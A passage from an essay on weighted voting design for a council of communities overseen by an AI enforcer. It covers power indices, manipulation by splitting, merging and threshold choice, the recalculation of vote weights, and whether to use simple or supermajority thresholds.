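Together, the halves have a smaller share of the power than A had, and every other community becomes more likely to decide the outcome. But if the halves always vote the same way, nothing changes. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) makes the same point about parties. Splitting may not affect a party's influence, but it can change how much money or other benefits the party can extract for its votes.

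Splitting can also increase a member's share of power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of three members with 2 votes each who must all agree. Each has a third of the power. If one of them splits into two members with 1 vote each, all four must agree, and the two new members together have half the power.

They also prove limits on what a member can gain or lose by splitting in two. In a council of *n* members, the two parts' combined Shapley–Shubik index is at most 2*n*/(*n* + 1) times the original member's index and at least 2/(*n* + 1) times it. For the council of five, these limits are five-thirds and one-third. The combined Banzhaf index can at most double and cannot fall below 1/*n* of the original value.

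Finding out whether a profitable split exists is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that for the Shapley–Shubik index and the absolute Banzhaf measure, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. But these results concern the worst cases and would not protect a council of communities. Aziz and colleagues simulated councils of 5 to 24 members and simply tried many ways of splitting a member in two. They found a profitable split in more than 95% of councils by the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 92% by the Banzhaf index. Most of the splits they tried were harmful, so a community would need to do the calculation first. (The simulations used random thresholds, including some far lower or higher than most real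 councils use.)

The Banzhaf index can be just as misleading when members merge. Aziz and colleagues describe a council, [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], in which the largest member's index falls from 47.8% to 47.2% when it takes over one of the smallest, even though its chance of deciding the outcome rises from 33/64 to 34/64.

### Choosing a threshold or a new member to weaken someone

Whoever sets the threshold can also choose which members have no influence. With the council's present votes, D and E are dummies, meaning their votes can never change the outcome, at a threshold of 85 but not at 80 or 90. A chair could therefore make them dummies by proposing 85 as a compromise between 80 and 90, without changing how many votes they hold.

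Aziz and colleagues cite 2008 work by Zuckerman and others on how a central authority can change members' power in this way. Petróczy shows that raising the IMF's threshold above 50% steadily reduces the United States' Banzhaf index, while the indices of medium-sized countries rise, fall and rise again. Two medium-sized countries with different numbers of votes could therefore disagree about a threshold even if both wanted to weaken the United States.

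Admitting new members can serve the same purpose. *Control by Adding Players* (2024) studies how hard it is to compute which newcomers would change or preserve a chosen member's power. In general, this is even harder than finding a profitable split. But for a council of five with a few applicants, an ordinary computer could check every combination almost instantly, so the founders should assume the communities will do so.

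### Who recalculates the votes?

Every admission, exit, split or merger can change how much power the same votes give a member, so the council would need a rule for reviewing vote weights. For example, if A absorbed E, it would have 45 votes and could amend the rules with B alone, which it can't do now.

According to Alon and Edelman, some counties in New York State recalculate their representatives' votes after each ten-yearly census, so that each town's Banzhaf index stays close to its share of the population. The ruling against Nassau County did not bind courts outside its federal district, and Essex and Washington counties were among those that kept using weighted votes.

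If recalculating the weights needed an amendment, A could refuse any change that reduced its power. If it needed only an instruction, B, C and D could order a recalculation that suited them. It would be safer to make recalculation automatic, with the founders fixing the formula, the source of population figures and the date in advance, so that the council would not vote on it.

The formula would have to specify how to measure the difference from the target. If the best rule is the one with the smallest total difference, [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and [7; 4, 3, 2, 1, 1] are equally good, but the first gives D three times as much power as E, and the second gives them equal power. If the formula squares the differences before adding them, the second rule is best. If it uses only the largest difference, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1] is better than either. Anyone who could choose the formula after seeing these results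 could choose which community to favour.

Only permanent changes in membership should trigger a recalculation, not suspensions like B's. The council should also publish the list of winning coalitions before each new rule takes effect, so every community can check the result without relying on the enforcer's calculation.

### Simple majorities or supermajorities?

The best argument for deciding everything by simple majority is that no minority can then preserve a mistake. The founders would write the enforcer's first rules before anyone had seen it apply them, and some would probably be wrong. Human officials sometimes make exceptions to a bad rule, but an AI might apply it everywhere. If correcting the rule takes 67 votes, a bare majority of A's citizens could use A's veto to keep it in force.

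Blocking a correction isn't neutral either, because the people who benefit from the mistake continue to benefit. Keynes warned the Americans that even the largest member can suffer. For example, gold-producing countries might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar when it needed to.

The argument for supermajorities is that a majority can correct its mistakes only if there is another fair vote. A, D and E needed just one instruction to suspend B, after which A no longer needed its partners. In an ordinary state, soldiers, judges or officials might refuse to carry out such an order, but an obedient enforcer would not, so the threshold might be the last obstacle. Blocking an amendment is also easier to reverse than suspending a community, because the council can reconsider the amendment the following year, while the suspended community has no vote on its own reinstatement.

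Both arguments depend on which mistakes a later vote can correct. Delay can do permanent harm too, for instance if the rules prevent the enforcer from stopping a new kind of attack and A vetoes a change. But most instructions, such as an order to reopen a road, are easy to reverse, which favours a simple majority. The case for a supermajority is stronger for suspending a vote or changing the weights, thresholds or membership, because those decisions can determine who wins every later vote.

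For those decisions, a two-thirds threshold with a cap of 30 votes seems better than the present amendment rule. No coalition with less than 60% of the population could pass such a decision, and no single community could block one. Communities formed by a split would have to share one cap, or A could recover its veto by dividing in two.
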